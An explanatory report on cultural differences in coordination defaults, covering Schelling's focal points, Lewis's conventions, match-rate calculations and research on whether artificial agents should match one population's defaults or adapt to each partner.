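# Cultural differences in coordination defaults, and whose defaults an artificial agent should match

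## How shared defaults let people coordinate without talking

A coordination default is the option a person picks, and expects others to pick, when several options would work equally well as long as everyone chose the same one. People rely on such defaults when they greet a stranger, look for a friend they have lost in a crowd, or decide whether to call back after a phone call drops. Many defaults hold only within one group, such as a country, a language community, a profession, or the users of a single product. An artificial agent that works alongside people needs defaults too, and its designers have to decide whose defaults it should match.

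The standard examples come from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling gave a list of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. One puzzle asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and an unseen partner named the same side. Others asked them to write any positive number or to check one of sixteen squares. In the best-known puzzle, each respondent had to meet somebody in New York City, with no place or time arranged and no way of getting in touch. An answer was correct only if enough people gave it.

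When people were asked to call heads or tails and match a partner's choice without communicating, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a million. When asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without arranging it beforehand, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

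Heads or tails is a matching game, in which two players win only if they independently choose the same option, and no option is worth more than another. If a match is worth 1 to each player and a miss 0, two heads is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing theirs alone. Two tails is also an equilibrium, and so is both players choosing at random. Schelling's respondents were using something other than the payoffs, which favour neither option and so give no reason to expect players to match more than half the time.

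When a man loses his wife in a department store, in Schelling's example, he cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she thinks he will go, and that depends on what she thinks he thinks. The couple can escape this regress if the shop has a place that both notice and both expect the other to notice. Schelling called this a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it without communicating. An option may stand out because it comes first, because it is symmetrical, because custom favours it, or because it is the only one of its kind. Schelling tested uniqueness with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

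Schelling wrote that what stands out depends "on time and place and who the people are", and his own results support this in small ways. He suspected that the Grand Central answer reflected his sample, which came from New Haven, Connecticut, where trains run to that station. When he asked 41 people to name a sum of money, all but three wrote a power of ten, and twelve of them chose a million dollars. Two of the three exceptions were $64 and $64,000, prizes from American quiz shows of the period, which would have meant nothing to a respondent in Lisbon. Profession can matter as much as country. Schelling thought that ordinary people lost on a circular plain might well go to its centre, but that only someone trained in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

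### Conventions

A focal point can solve a problem that the players have never faced before, but most everyday coordination has a history. The philosopher David Lewis built his theory in *Convention* (1969) on that history. If two people found each other at a certain corner yesterday and lose each other again today, both have a reason to go back there. Lewis treated precedent as one more way for an option to stand out, in this case because the option worked last time.

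However, people can interpret the same precedent differently. Suppose Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line went dead, and Ann rang back and reached him. Today Ben rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Ann might ring back because she did so yesterday, or Ben might because he is the original caller this time. Lewis pointed out that any precedent fits countless such analogies, and that precedent works only because people have learned to notice mostly the same ones. Two people who learned in different places may notice different ones.

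Once many precedents pile up, a convention can form. In ordinary terms, a convention is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem that people keep following because they expect everyone else to. Lewis's full definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is stricter. A regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must be a possible alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each member knows it, knows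 that the others know it, and so on.

Two features of the definition matter for an artificial agent. First, it defines a convention relative to a population, so a regularity that is a convention in one group may not be one in another. Second, it requires a rival regularity, which means another group could have solved the same problem differently. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, to use the examples in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophy paper which holds that Lewis's account is still arguably the received view. Groups also differ in which side of the road they drive on. Lewis himself used the example of language. People do better speaking English among English speakers and Welsh among Welsh speakers, and in the long run it matters comparatively little to anyone which of the two their neighbours speak.

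Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. The objection most relevant to matching games is that Lewis requires too much conformity. Margaret Gilbert's example is a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis went on to allow occasional exceptions and sketched a way to measure how far a regularity meets each clause, but a split of 36 heads to 6 tails is much looser than a rule with occasional exceptions. This report therefore describes each coordination default partly by the share of the population that picks it. A default may be a convention in Lewis's sense or a focal point with no history.

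### Three kinds of salience

In 1994 the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden distinguished three explanations for why people converge on heads, each based on a different kind of salience, or standing out. *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) discusses all three in relation to culture.

An option has primary salience when its label is the first to come to mind for a player who sees no reason to choose one option over another. Two people may then match without trying to. For example, both may say "rose" when asked to name a flower.

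A player using secondary salience guesses which option will come to their partner's mind first and chooses it, expecting the partner to choose it too. Someone who thinks of tails first will still say heads if they believe most people think of heads first.

Under Schelling salience, a player looks for a selection rule that would tend to bring both players to the same choice if both followed it, instead of guessing what the partner is thinking. When Schelling asked people to write a positive number, two-fifths wrote 1, which he attributed to logic. People may have many different favourite numbers, but everyone who follows the rule "take the smallest" picks 1.

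Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested the distinction on 178 subjects. They told some to pick any answer to each question, and others to try to match a partner's answer. The first group matched more often than chance, which is evidence of primary salience. The second group matched more often still, so they must have used some further reasoning. In the coin question, 87% of them chose heads, almost exactly the proportion Schelling found. This comparison cannot distinguish secondary from Schelling salience, since either would make the second group match more often than the first.

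Culture can affect each kind of salience in a different way. Primary salience, or what comes to mind first, depends on what a person has seen and heard, and Mehta and her colleagues expected it to agree more closely among people with common experiences and backgrounds. Abitbol adds findings from psychology, including an experiment in which Japanese viewers of animated underwater scenes said more about the background than American viewers did. This difference in attention does not show that the two groups would choose differently in a matching game, but differences of this sort could lead them to.

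Secondary salience rests on a belief about how often each option comes to mind for people in what Mehta and her colleagues called "the relevant population". A player can misjudge these frequencies, or judge them correctly for a population the other player doesn't belong to. Even when both players know that they come from different places, they fail to coordinate if each switches to the other's default, just as they would if neither switched.

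Some rules for selecting an option probably carry over between cultures more easily than specific choices do. Anybody who can count can see that a map has only one house. But a rule helps only if both players think of it, and several rules usually fit the same problem. One option may be first on the list and another the largest. Lewis noted that when different options are unique in different respects, players need to be "alike in the relative importance they attach" to those respects. He thought they often were, based on Schelling's respondents, who were mostly answering alongside people much like themselves.

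Abitbol therefore predicted that a culturally mixed group would match less often than a uniform one. The prediction needs testing against data, and estimating the size of the drop in matching takes a little arithmetic.

### Match rates

The match rate is the probability that two players choose the same option. Suppose a population chooses option 1 with share p₁, option 2 with share p₂, and so on. Draw two members at random and let them choose independently. Both choose option 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both choose option 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and the match rate is the sum over all the options:

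match rate within a population = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

In Schelling's coin question, 36 of 42 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, which gives a match rate of about 0.76. This is lower than the 86% who chose heads because a pair succeeds only when both members choose the same side.

If the players come from two populations, the second with shares q₁, q₂ and so on, the same reasoning gives the sum of the products:

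match rate between two populations = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

An agent facing a single population can do better than the population's own members because it can choose how often it plays each option. Its match rate is an average of the population's shares, weighted by how often the agent plays each option, so it cannot exceed the largest share. The agent therefore does best by always playing the most common choice. Against Schelling's respondents, always saying heads gives a match rate of 0.86. An agent that copied their distribution, saying heads six times in seven and tails once, would get only 0.76, the rate at which the respondents match each other.

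The shares in these formulas have to reflect what people choose when they face the agent. Because of secondary salience, a person who believes that the partner is a machine may reason about what a machine would find obvious, so figures collected from people playing one another may not apply.

Now suppose two populations favor different options. In population A, 80% choose option 1 and 20% option 2. In population B, 30% choose option 1 and 70% option 2. Two members of A match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and two members of B match with probability 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. A member of A and a member of B match with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

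| Player | Partner from A | Partner from B |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Member of B | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Agent that always plays option 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Agent that always plays option 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Agent that tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mixed pairs match less often than people with no default, who would choose at random. With two options, this happens whenever population A favours option 1 and population B favours option 2. If p₁ and q₁ are the shares of A and B that choose option 1, the match rate between them is 0.5 + 2(p₁ − 0.5)(q₁ − 0.5), which is below 0.5 when p₁ is above 0.5 and q₁ is below it. An agent that always plays option 1 matches A's members more often than they match each other, but it matches B's members less often than A's members do.

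A difference between populations does not always call for a different choice, though. Suppose members of a population C choose option 1 in 60% of cases and option 2 in 40%. Option 1 is the most common choice in both A and C, so the agent should play it with either, succeeding with probability 0.80 with A and 0.60 with C. Members of C even match members of A (0.56) more often than they match one another (0.52). A study that reports different shares in two countries is therefore a reason for an agent to behave differently in them only if the most common choice also differs.

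When it does change, as between A and B, an agent that will meet partners from both can follow one of three policies. With a fixed target, it always plays the most common choice in one chosen population. With partner adaptation, it estimates each partner's defaults and plays accordingly. With neutral tie-breaking, it ignores cues whose meaning varies between populations and either uses cues that its designers expect to hold everywhere or chooses at random.

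## The case for matching one population

Designers of most artificial agents can identify the users in advance. A company sells a warehouse robot to warehouses in particular countries, and a hospital buys scheduling software for its own staff. The designers can then find out what those people usually choose and make the agent choose the same thing. No other policy has a higher match rate against a single population. A fixed target also makes the agent predictable, so people can learn what it will do, a benefit the match rate doesn't measure.

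Some populations even write their defaults down. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can tell each other about them only through a limited supply of hints. The players on hanab.live, a public website for the game, publish a system of conventions for inferring more from a hint than its literal meaning. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, replayed 9,017 card plays from this site. For each one, they calculated how likely it was to fail if the player knew only the literal hints and the visible cards. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted. Conventions may not explain the whole difference, since partners who tend to hint at playable cards would also produce one. These players also probably use conventions more than casual players do. But an agent built for this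 site can follow the published system, and if it took every hint literally, it would miss whatever else its partners meant.

### Focal point learning

Most publics publish nothing of the kind, so designers have to collect people's choices and generalise from them. The obvious method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to predict which option a person will pick. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, found that ordinary classifiers did little better than guessing when they received a raw description of each game. Human answers are noisy, and a raw description gives a program no clue about which features people care about. Their own method, focal point learning, first rewrites each game as a list of the ways in which each option stands out. It uses four rules:

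- Centrality favours options in the middle of the set, such as the centre square of a 3-by-3 grid.
- Extremeness favours options at the end of some scale, such as the tallest or the smallest.
- Firstness favours the option that comes first in a list or lies closest to the player.
- Singularity favours options that differ from the rest, such as the only triangle among circles.

The designer decides what each rule means in each game, and a program scores every option on every rule. A game with three options becomes twelve numbers. The classifier trains on these numbers and the options people chose, and never receives the original description.

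One of the test games, Pick the Pile, shows how the scoring works. The board is a 5-by-5 grid of white, yellow and red squares, with a starting square and three identical piles of money. Each player has to pick the pile that most other players would pick. Zuckerman and colleagues took firstness to mean closeness to the starting square, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. They took singularity to mean the rarity of the colour under the pile, so a pile on white scores 1 − 12/25, or about 0.5, if 12 of the 25 squares are white. A pile exactly between two others would score on centrality, and extremeness played no part. On one of their boards no pile was central, and the other two rules gave these scores:

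| Pile | Steps from start | Firstness | Squares of the same colour | Singularity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 7 of 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 12 of 25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 12 of 25 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

An agent that averages the scores picks pile 1. Averaging assumes that closeness and colour matter equally to people, which is only a guess. If players cared more than twice as much about closeness as about colour, pile 2 would score higher. Training replaces the guess with an estimate by adjusting the influence of each rule so that the classifier's predictions match the recorded human choices more often. Zuckerman and colleagues used two kinds of classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network, and both can combine the scores in more complicated ways than a weighted average.

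The researchers tested the method on three games, training it on two-thirds of the answers and testing it on the rest. For Pick the Pile, they gathered about 3,000 answers from more than 275 internet users. In the second game, 82 first-year students each tried to vote for the same candidate as an unknown partner, choosing from five candidates who differed in sex, age, height and profession. In the third game, 78 students tried to mark the same shape in a row of seven circles, rectangles and triangles.

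The classifiers trained on raw descriptions matched the human player's choice only about 5 to 10 percentage points more often than random guessing would. Focal point learning was correct 40 to 80% more often than they were, a gain of 28 percentage points for the piles, 22 for the candidates and 18 for the shapes. The untrained agent that averaged the scores also beat the ordinary classifiers, but it guessed when the top two options had similar scores. Focal point learning did best when one option scored clearly higher than the others, and it matched the human choice in 78% of the Pick the Pile games with the widest gaps.

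Zuckerman and colleagues then changed the board to a 6-by-4 grid with four black-and-white textures in place of colours, and collected new answers from 85 students. Without retraining, the focal point learner's accuracy fell only about 5 points, to around 62%, against 33% for guessing. The ordinary classifier fell to chance. In a harder version, players could choose any of eight squares with pictures of trees, grass, stones or lakes. The focal point learner predicted 34% of these choices and the ordinary classifier 16%.

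Focal point learning gives an agent a fixed target, the people who supplied the answers, because the trained classifier treats every partner alike. For Pick the Pile, the researchers reached participants through mailing lists and forums about AI, a narrower group than "internet users from around the world" suggests. The participants were also trying to match other people rather than a machine.

Designers also have to measure people's choices on the problem exactly as the agent's partners will see it. When Zuckerman and colleagues asked "Heads or tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads, much as Schelling's respondents had. When they asked "Tails or heads?", 13 of 29 chose heads. The second split is too close to show that tails is the more common choice, but heads lost most of its lead.

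### The "Cohen" test

The three games were meant to be free of cultural associations, but the researchers also tested an option that had one. The five candidates in the original election game had numbers. In a new version they had surnames, in the order Brown, Cohen, Jones, Mitchell and White. Cohen is one of the most common surnames in Israel, where the experiment took place, and the researchers assumed the other four would mean little to most of the students. Students chose the second candidate 16% of the time when the candidates had numbers and 27% of the time when that candidate was named Cohen, even though the candidates' other attributes still varied at random.

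The researchers then gave the agent a rule for this local cue by adding 0.15 to the second candidate's singularity score, and its rate of correct classification rose by 9%. They do not say whether this means nine percentage points or 9% of the previous rate, and they use the per cent sign both ways elsewhere. Their other figures suggest that the agent correctly predicted roughly half of the choices in the original election game. If the rate was similar here before the change, a relative gain of 9% would be only four or five percentage points.

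On either interpretation, the gain supports a fixed target, because knowing the public improved the agent's predictions. But someone who knew that public had to write the rule by hand. The name was also useful just as a tie-breaker, since an agent that always voted for Cohen would have matched only 27% of the students. In a country where Cohen is one surname among many, the same 0.15 could push the agent towards the wrong candidate.

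### Learning a convention from a small sample

Focal point learning needs a lot of data from varied people, and Zuckerman and colleagues concede that collecting it may cost too much for some uses. Far fewer observations may be enough when the same problem keeps recurring and has only a few possible solutions. In population A from the earlier example, where 80% choose option 1, a random sample of five people will contain a majority for option 1 about 94% of the time. In population C, where 60% choose it, the figure is 68%, and designers would need about 65 observations to reach 95%. Picking the wrong option would also matter less in C, where the agent would match 40% of partners instead of 60%, than in A, where it would match 20% instead of 80%.

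Driving involves many linked choices, so an agent cannot learn it by counting what most people do. Designers often train such agents by self-play, in which copies of an agent practise together in a simulation. This can produce a convention that works among the copies but fails with everyone else. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten simulated drivers to reach goals on a grid without colliding. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A driver moved into a group with the opposite habit scored badly.

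They gave the agent a few recorded actions from the group it would join. During training, it still earned reward for reaching its goals, but a second term in the training objective favoured policies that made the recorded actions likely. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough to get it to drive on the group's side of the road. An agent trained only to imitate those 20 actions, with no self-play, drove poorly. The agent learns to drive through self-play, so the recorded actions only have to determine which of the conventions open to skilled drivers it follows.

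The sample can lead to a convention that self-play would miss. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, two agents could each gather plants for a small reward or catch a stag together for a larger one. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting, but self-play with a moderate number of observations of hunters often did. However, the groups in their experiments consisted of other trained agents, and they assume that the group already follows one stable convention. A human population split 60 to 40 between two conventions does not fit that assumption well.

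Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, trained an agent with fewer examples that pair a situation with the matching action. They added recordings of the group's actions without the situations that prompted them, much as a French driver in England can see that everybody keeps left without knowing what each driver was looking at or thinking. They trained a second network to tell the group's actions from the agent's, and trained the agent to fool it. With this help, the agent needed as few as two paired examples. They also warn that if the recorded actions do not represent the group, the method will teach the agent a different convention.

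More recent work uses recordings of people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars on about 20 billion steps of self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from a model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. Placed among recorded human traffic, these cars caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios, compared with 2.1% for cars trained by self-play alone and 1.6% for a model that imitated 52 days of human driving. On the 200 hardest scenarios, the rate for the cars trained with the 30 minutes of human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8%. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, so these figures do not show how real drivers would cope with it. Researchers often use such stand-ins because tests with people are expensive, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying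 Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026).

### Predictable partners

When people coordinate, they often make themselves easier to predict. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* summarises work by Vesper and colleagues, who found that people varied their timing less when they had to time their actions together with little information about each other. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that good encounters were also more predictable than bad ones in a traffic game with 96 participants. One player controlled a car, the other a pedestrian, and both wanted to cross the same junction first. In the best of the 3,456 encounters, it became clear early who would go first. The researchers turned this and two other regularities into instructions for five language models, and all five coordinated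 better with recorded human players. A smaller model that learned from this approach then played live against people and scored 43% higher than pairs of people did.

A predictable agent also lets the person do the adjusting. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026), 150 people played a card game with partners that followed programmed rules. The two players had to lay down numbered cards in ascending order without communicating, so each could learn about the other's cards only from how long the other waited. People adapted to their partner over the game's ten levels, while none of the AI models that played it adapted efficiently. If people are better at adapting than the agent is, it may be sensible to keep the agent's behaviour fixed and let them adapt. However, the experiment does not directly compare this arrangement with one in which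 the agent adapts, and some of the programmed partners adjusted their own pace.

Coordination can also fail when both sides try to adapt. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes pairs of language-model agents that had just failed to match in a repeated game. Each expected the other to switch, so neither did, and they failed again. Two people whose phone call drops can get stuck the same way if each waits for the other to call back. If one side is known never to switch, the other knows that it must switch for them to match.

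This benefit depends on the agent staying the same over time. Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that users learn what a system does well over many interactions, and that updates should remain compatible with what they have learned. By the same reasoning, a company that moved its agent from one population's defaults to another's would make its experienced users relearn what to expect from it.

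There is some evidence that people like predictable partners too. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people preferred Hanabi partners that followed hand-written rules over partners that had learned by trial and error, although both scored about the same. In three of the five kitchens of a cooking game, participants in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) steered their AI partner towards a single behaviour even when other settings would have scored as well or better. But the same participants preferred a partner whose settings they could control over one with fixed settings. They seem to have wanted an agent that behaved consistently in a way they had chosen, and an agent that always matches one population would be consistent but wouldn't give them that choice.

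### Choosing the target

Designers whose agent will meet more than one population still have to decide which to match. Return to populations A and B, where 80% of A and 30% of B choose option 1, and let *a* be the share of the agent's partners who come from A. The two possible fixed targets then have these match rates:

always option 1: 0.8*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.5*a*

always option 2: 0.2*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*) = 0.7 − 0.5*a*

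They are equal when *a* is 0.4, so option 1 is the better target whenever A makes up more than 40% of partners. The threshold is below half because A's members agree with one another more than B's do. Option 1 leads by 60 points in A, while option 2 leads by 40 points in B, so each partner from A counts as much as one and a half partners from B. If 45% of partners come from A, the agent should still match A, even though most come from B. Designers therefore do not need to know the mix exactly. A team that chooses option 1 because it expects 70% of partners to come from A has still chosen correctly if the true figure is 45%.

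When 70% of partners come from A, an agent that chooses option 1 matches 65% of its partners overall but only 30% of those from B. Members of B would match more often with an agent that tossed a coin, and they match one another 58% of the time. They make up 30% of the partners but account for 60% of the failures. The overall match rate doesn't show this disparity, and it would rise if partners from B gave up and left.

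Predictability helps these people somewhat, because a member of B who meets the agent often can learn that it always plays option 1 and match it every time. But most members of A have nothing to learn, so nearly all the effort falls on B, and nobody can learn the agent's habits before a first meeting. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) describes a cooking game in which agents that had trained only with copies of themselves kept moving round the kitchen in one direction, repeatedly colliding with people until the person gave way. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević et al., 2025) warns that rigid conventions can be a safety risk where people cannot adapt.

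A better reply is to draw the target population more narrowly. If A and B live in different countries or use different products, the designers can ship one agent that plays option 1 and another that plays option 2. Their match rates are 80% and 70%, which averages 77% for the same mix of partners, and members of B do better with their agent than with each other. A group can be narrower than a country. Zuckerman and colleagues tested Pick the Pile on 14 graduate students in computer science who knew their partners were classmates. The students tended to choose piles in the same row or column as the starting square, even when another pile was fewer steps away. Several worked in robotics and explained afterwards that turning is inefficient for a robot, and that they had expected their classmates to think of this too. An agent trained on the general public's choices would probably have missed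 this preference.

Narrower targets have drawbacks too. Each group needs its own data, and a class of 14 cannot supply much. People also belong to several groups at once, and the students in that class were computer scientists as well as roboticists. Most importantly, designers need a boundary they can identify before the agent starts work, such as a national border or a separate product. When members of A and B use the same agent in the same building, there is no such boundary, so the agent can serve both well only by working out which group each partner belongs to.

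## The case for adapting to each partner

People share buildings and phone lines with members of other groups too, and they seldom treat everyone alike. They start with a guess about what a stranger of a certain kind probably knows, then revise it as they see the stranger's own habits. An agent that adapts to its partners would do much the same.

### Common ground

In *Common ground* (Clark, 1996), a chapter of *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark describes what people rely on when they act together. Two people's common ground is the knowledge and beliefs that they share and take each other to share. In Clark's example, he and his son are looking at a conch shell on a beach. Each sees the shell and can tell that the other sees it, so they have a basis for treating it as something they both know about.

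Clark argues that something can coordinate two people only if it gives them a basis of this kind. One person's private knowledge about the other is not enough. Sherlock Holmes may work out from a man's calluses that he is a shoemaker, but the man's trade isn't common ground until the man realises that Holmes can tell.

Clark calls common ground personal when it comes from shared experience, such as an earlier conversation. Strangers have no personal common ground, so they have to rely on communal common ground, which comes from the communities they belong to. When Clark learns that someone he has met loves classical music, as he does, he can assume she knows what a minor key is. Communities also nest inside one another. A San Franciscan and a Los Angeleno can each assume that the other knows what Californians generally know, but nothing more local.

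People are often good at judging what a community knows. Clark describes a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which students at Columbia University estimated how many of their fellow students could identify various public figures from photographs. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true numbers. The estimates were also biased by what each student knew. Students who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much easier to recognise than the other students did.

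People can also work out which community a stranger belongs to. Ellen Isaacs and Clark had 32 pairs of people arrange postcards of New York landmarks. One person described the cards and the other put them in order. Nobody knew beforehand who was a New Yorker. After two postcards, people could tell New Yorkers from others 85% of the time, from clues such as whether somebody named a building or described its shape. In another study, a student asked pedestrians in Boston the way to a department store. They gave short directions when he had a local accent and fuller ones when he put on a rural Missouri accent.

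Guesses about what a partner knows can be wrong for years. Clark reports that many people with non-local accents complain that locals give them directions meant for visitors, no matter how long they have lived in the area.

### A model with a community layer and a partner layer

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, built a mathematical model of how people combine communal and personal knowledge when they settle on names for things. The model is Bayesian, which means that it represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It is also hierarchical, because beliefs about each partner depend on beliefs about the community the partners come from. For one partner, the rule is:

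P(partner, community | observations) ∝ P(observations | partner) × P(partner | community) × P(community)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that a partner with certain habits would act as this one did. The second is the probability of finding those habits in a certain kind of community, and the third is how plausible that kind of community was to begin with. Before any observations, the model's predictions for a partner are based on how the community behaves. As observations build up, the partner's own record outweighs the community's.

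The same observations also change beliefs about the community, but by less, since an odd habit may be peculiar to one person. If several partners share the habit, the model starts to predict it in strangers. In most of the simulations, Hawkins and colleagues also discounted observations by a fifth for each step back in time, so that early misunderstandings would not keep interfering.

In one test of the hierarchical model, one player describes an abstract figure and another has to pick it out from a set. In such games, a description like "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" shrinks to "martini" within three to six repetitions. The model predicts that speakers will go back to longer descriptions with a new partner, but that these opening descriptions will get shorter from one partner to the next. A speaker who kept one set of expectations for everybody would instead go on saying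 "martini" to a new partner, while one who learned about each partner separately would start again with the long description every time.

Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four, and each person played sixteen rounds with each of the other three. The results followed the hierarchical model's predictions. Their regression estimates imply that descriptions shortened by about 17% with each repetition, grew by about 54% when the partner changed, and started about 18% shorter with each successive partner. Group members who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words. In simulations of speakers with one set of expectations for everybody, agreement between current partners fell from 99% to 85% at the first change of partner, a drop that the human players did not show.

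Practice could explain part of the shortening, because people may get better at describing shapes. Hawkins and colleagues reply that different groups settled on different names, which practice alone would not produce.

Their second experiment showed that a pair's conventions also depend on the task. Pairs of players had to identify coloured and patterned shapes with a supply of made-up words. Pairs who regularly had to distinguish between close variants, such as two shades of blue square, used an average of 8.3 different words per block of trials, compared with 5.5 for pairs who never had to. An agent that has learned a partner's habits in one task should therefore be careful about assuming the same habits in another.

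The two-layer model does not represent groups like A and B within one public. *Respect the code* (Hawkins, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer for them between the partner and the whole population. In its experiment, 132 people in groups of four played the same kind of naming game as members of a red or a blue team. Afterwards they described the shapes for a new member of their own team and for a new member of the other team. These descriptions averaged 8.0 words for their own team and 8.9 for the other, compared with 9.4 for the first partner they had played with. The difference between teams is small, but the teams were arbitrary and the players had no evidence that the other team spoke differently, so people seem to treat group membership as relevant by default.

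In all these experiments, the players could message each other and learned after every round whether they had understood each other. An agent in a matching game may get much less information, so the value of adapting depends on how much it can learn about a partner and how soon.

### What a guess about the group is worth

Return to populations A and B, where 80% and 30% choose option 1, and suppose again that 70% of the agent's partners come from A. Always playing option 1 gives a match rate of 0.65, and an agent that knew every partner's group would reach 0.77, the same as shipping a separate agent to each. If the agent has to guess, let *g* be the probability that it guesses correctly, whichever group the partner belongs to. It matches a partner from A with probability 0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) and a partner from B with probability 0.7*g* + 0.3(1 − *g*). Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives:

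match rate = 0.23 + 0.54*g*

The match rate from adapting is higher than 0.65 only if *g* is above 0.42/0.54, or about 78%. The threshold is high because most partners come from A, and because mistaking a member of A for a member of B lowers the chance of a match by 60 percentage points, while the reverse mistake lowers it by 40. If the agent guessed as accurately as the people who sorted New York postcards (85%), the match rate would be 0.69.

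Missing members of B and mislabeling members of A affect the result separately. In this example, the agent gains from its guesses whenever the share of B's members it labels as B is more than three and a half times the share of A's members it labels as B. If it spots only half of B's members but mislabels 5% of A's, it still reaches 0.69. An agent can therefore start from the fixed target and depart from it only on strong evidence.

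The overall match rate also doesn't show how each group fares. An agent that guesses correctly 75% of the time has an overall match rate of 63.5%, 1.5 points below the fixed target's. But it matches 65% of partners from A and 60% of those from B, whereas the fixed target matches 80% and 30%. A designer could reasonably accept the lower overall rate to close most of the gap between the groups.

When the agent meets the same partner repeatedly, it can use the partner's choices as evidence. Its starting probability that the partner is from B is 0.30. If the partner chooses option 2, Bayes' rule gives:

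P(B | option 2) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60

Each option would now match with probability 0.50, so the agent is indifferent between them. A second choice of option 2 raises the probability of B to 0.84, and the agent should switch. The table shows the position after several short histories.

| Partner's choices so far | Probability that partner is from B | Match rate of option 1 | Match rate of option 2 |
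|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Option 1 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Option 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Option 2 twice | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Option 2 twice, then option 1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A single observation doesn't improve this agent's match rate, because no single choice gives it a reason to switch from option 1. After two observations, its average match rate across all partners rises to 0.69.

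These figures apply if each member of a group chooses afresh every time, with the group's probabilities. Suppose instead that 80% of A's members always choose option 1 and the other 20% always choose option 2, and that each of B's members also always makes the same choice. After one meeting, the agent can match the partner every time by copying their last choice, so the partner's group matters only at the first meeting. Most people probably fall somewhere in between, which is why the hierarchical model has a layer for the partner as well as one for the community. This lets an agent treat a person as a typical member of a group at first and as an individual later.

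Adapting to each partner helps most in long relationships, such as those with a household assistant or a colleague on the same shift. An agent with fixed defaults also does better in these relationships once its partners have learned its habits.

### When both sides adapt

The calculations so far treat partners as people who keep choosing as they always have. However, partners adapt too. Suppose a person and an agent have just chosen different options out of two, and each switches on the next attempt with probability *s*. They match only if exactly one of them switches:

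match rate after a mismatch = *s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)*s* = 2*s*(1 − *s*)

If two partners with different defaults each independently switch to the other's with probability *s*, they match at most half the time, when *s* is one half. If both switch 90% of the time, they match only 18% of the time, and if both always switch, they never match.

The hierarchical model has the same difficulty when both players use it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that after a misunderstanding the speaker and the listener learn from different evidence. The listener finds out which figure the speaker meant by a word, while the speaker finds out which figure the listener took it to mean. Each may then move towards the other's meaning.

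Accommodation can also fail at a first meeting. Suppose the agent knows that its partner comes from B and plays option 2. Some members of B may assume that the agent was built for A's majority and choose option 1 to suit it. If a fraction *c* of them do so, the share of B choosing option 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.7(1 − *c*). Once *c* is above two-sevenths, or about 29%, most members of B choose option 1, and the agent would do better to play option 1 with everyone, even though it is right about the partner's group. As in Clark's discussion of Holmes and the shoemaker, the agent knows something about the partner that the partner doesn't know it knows.

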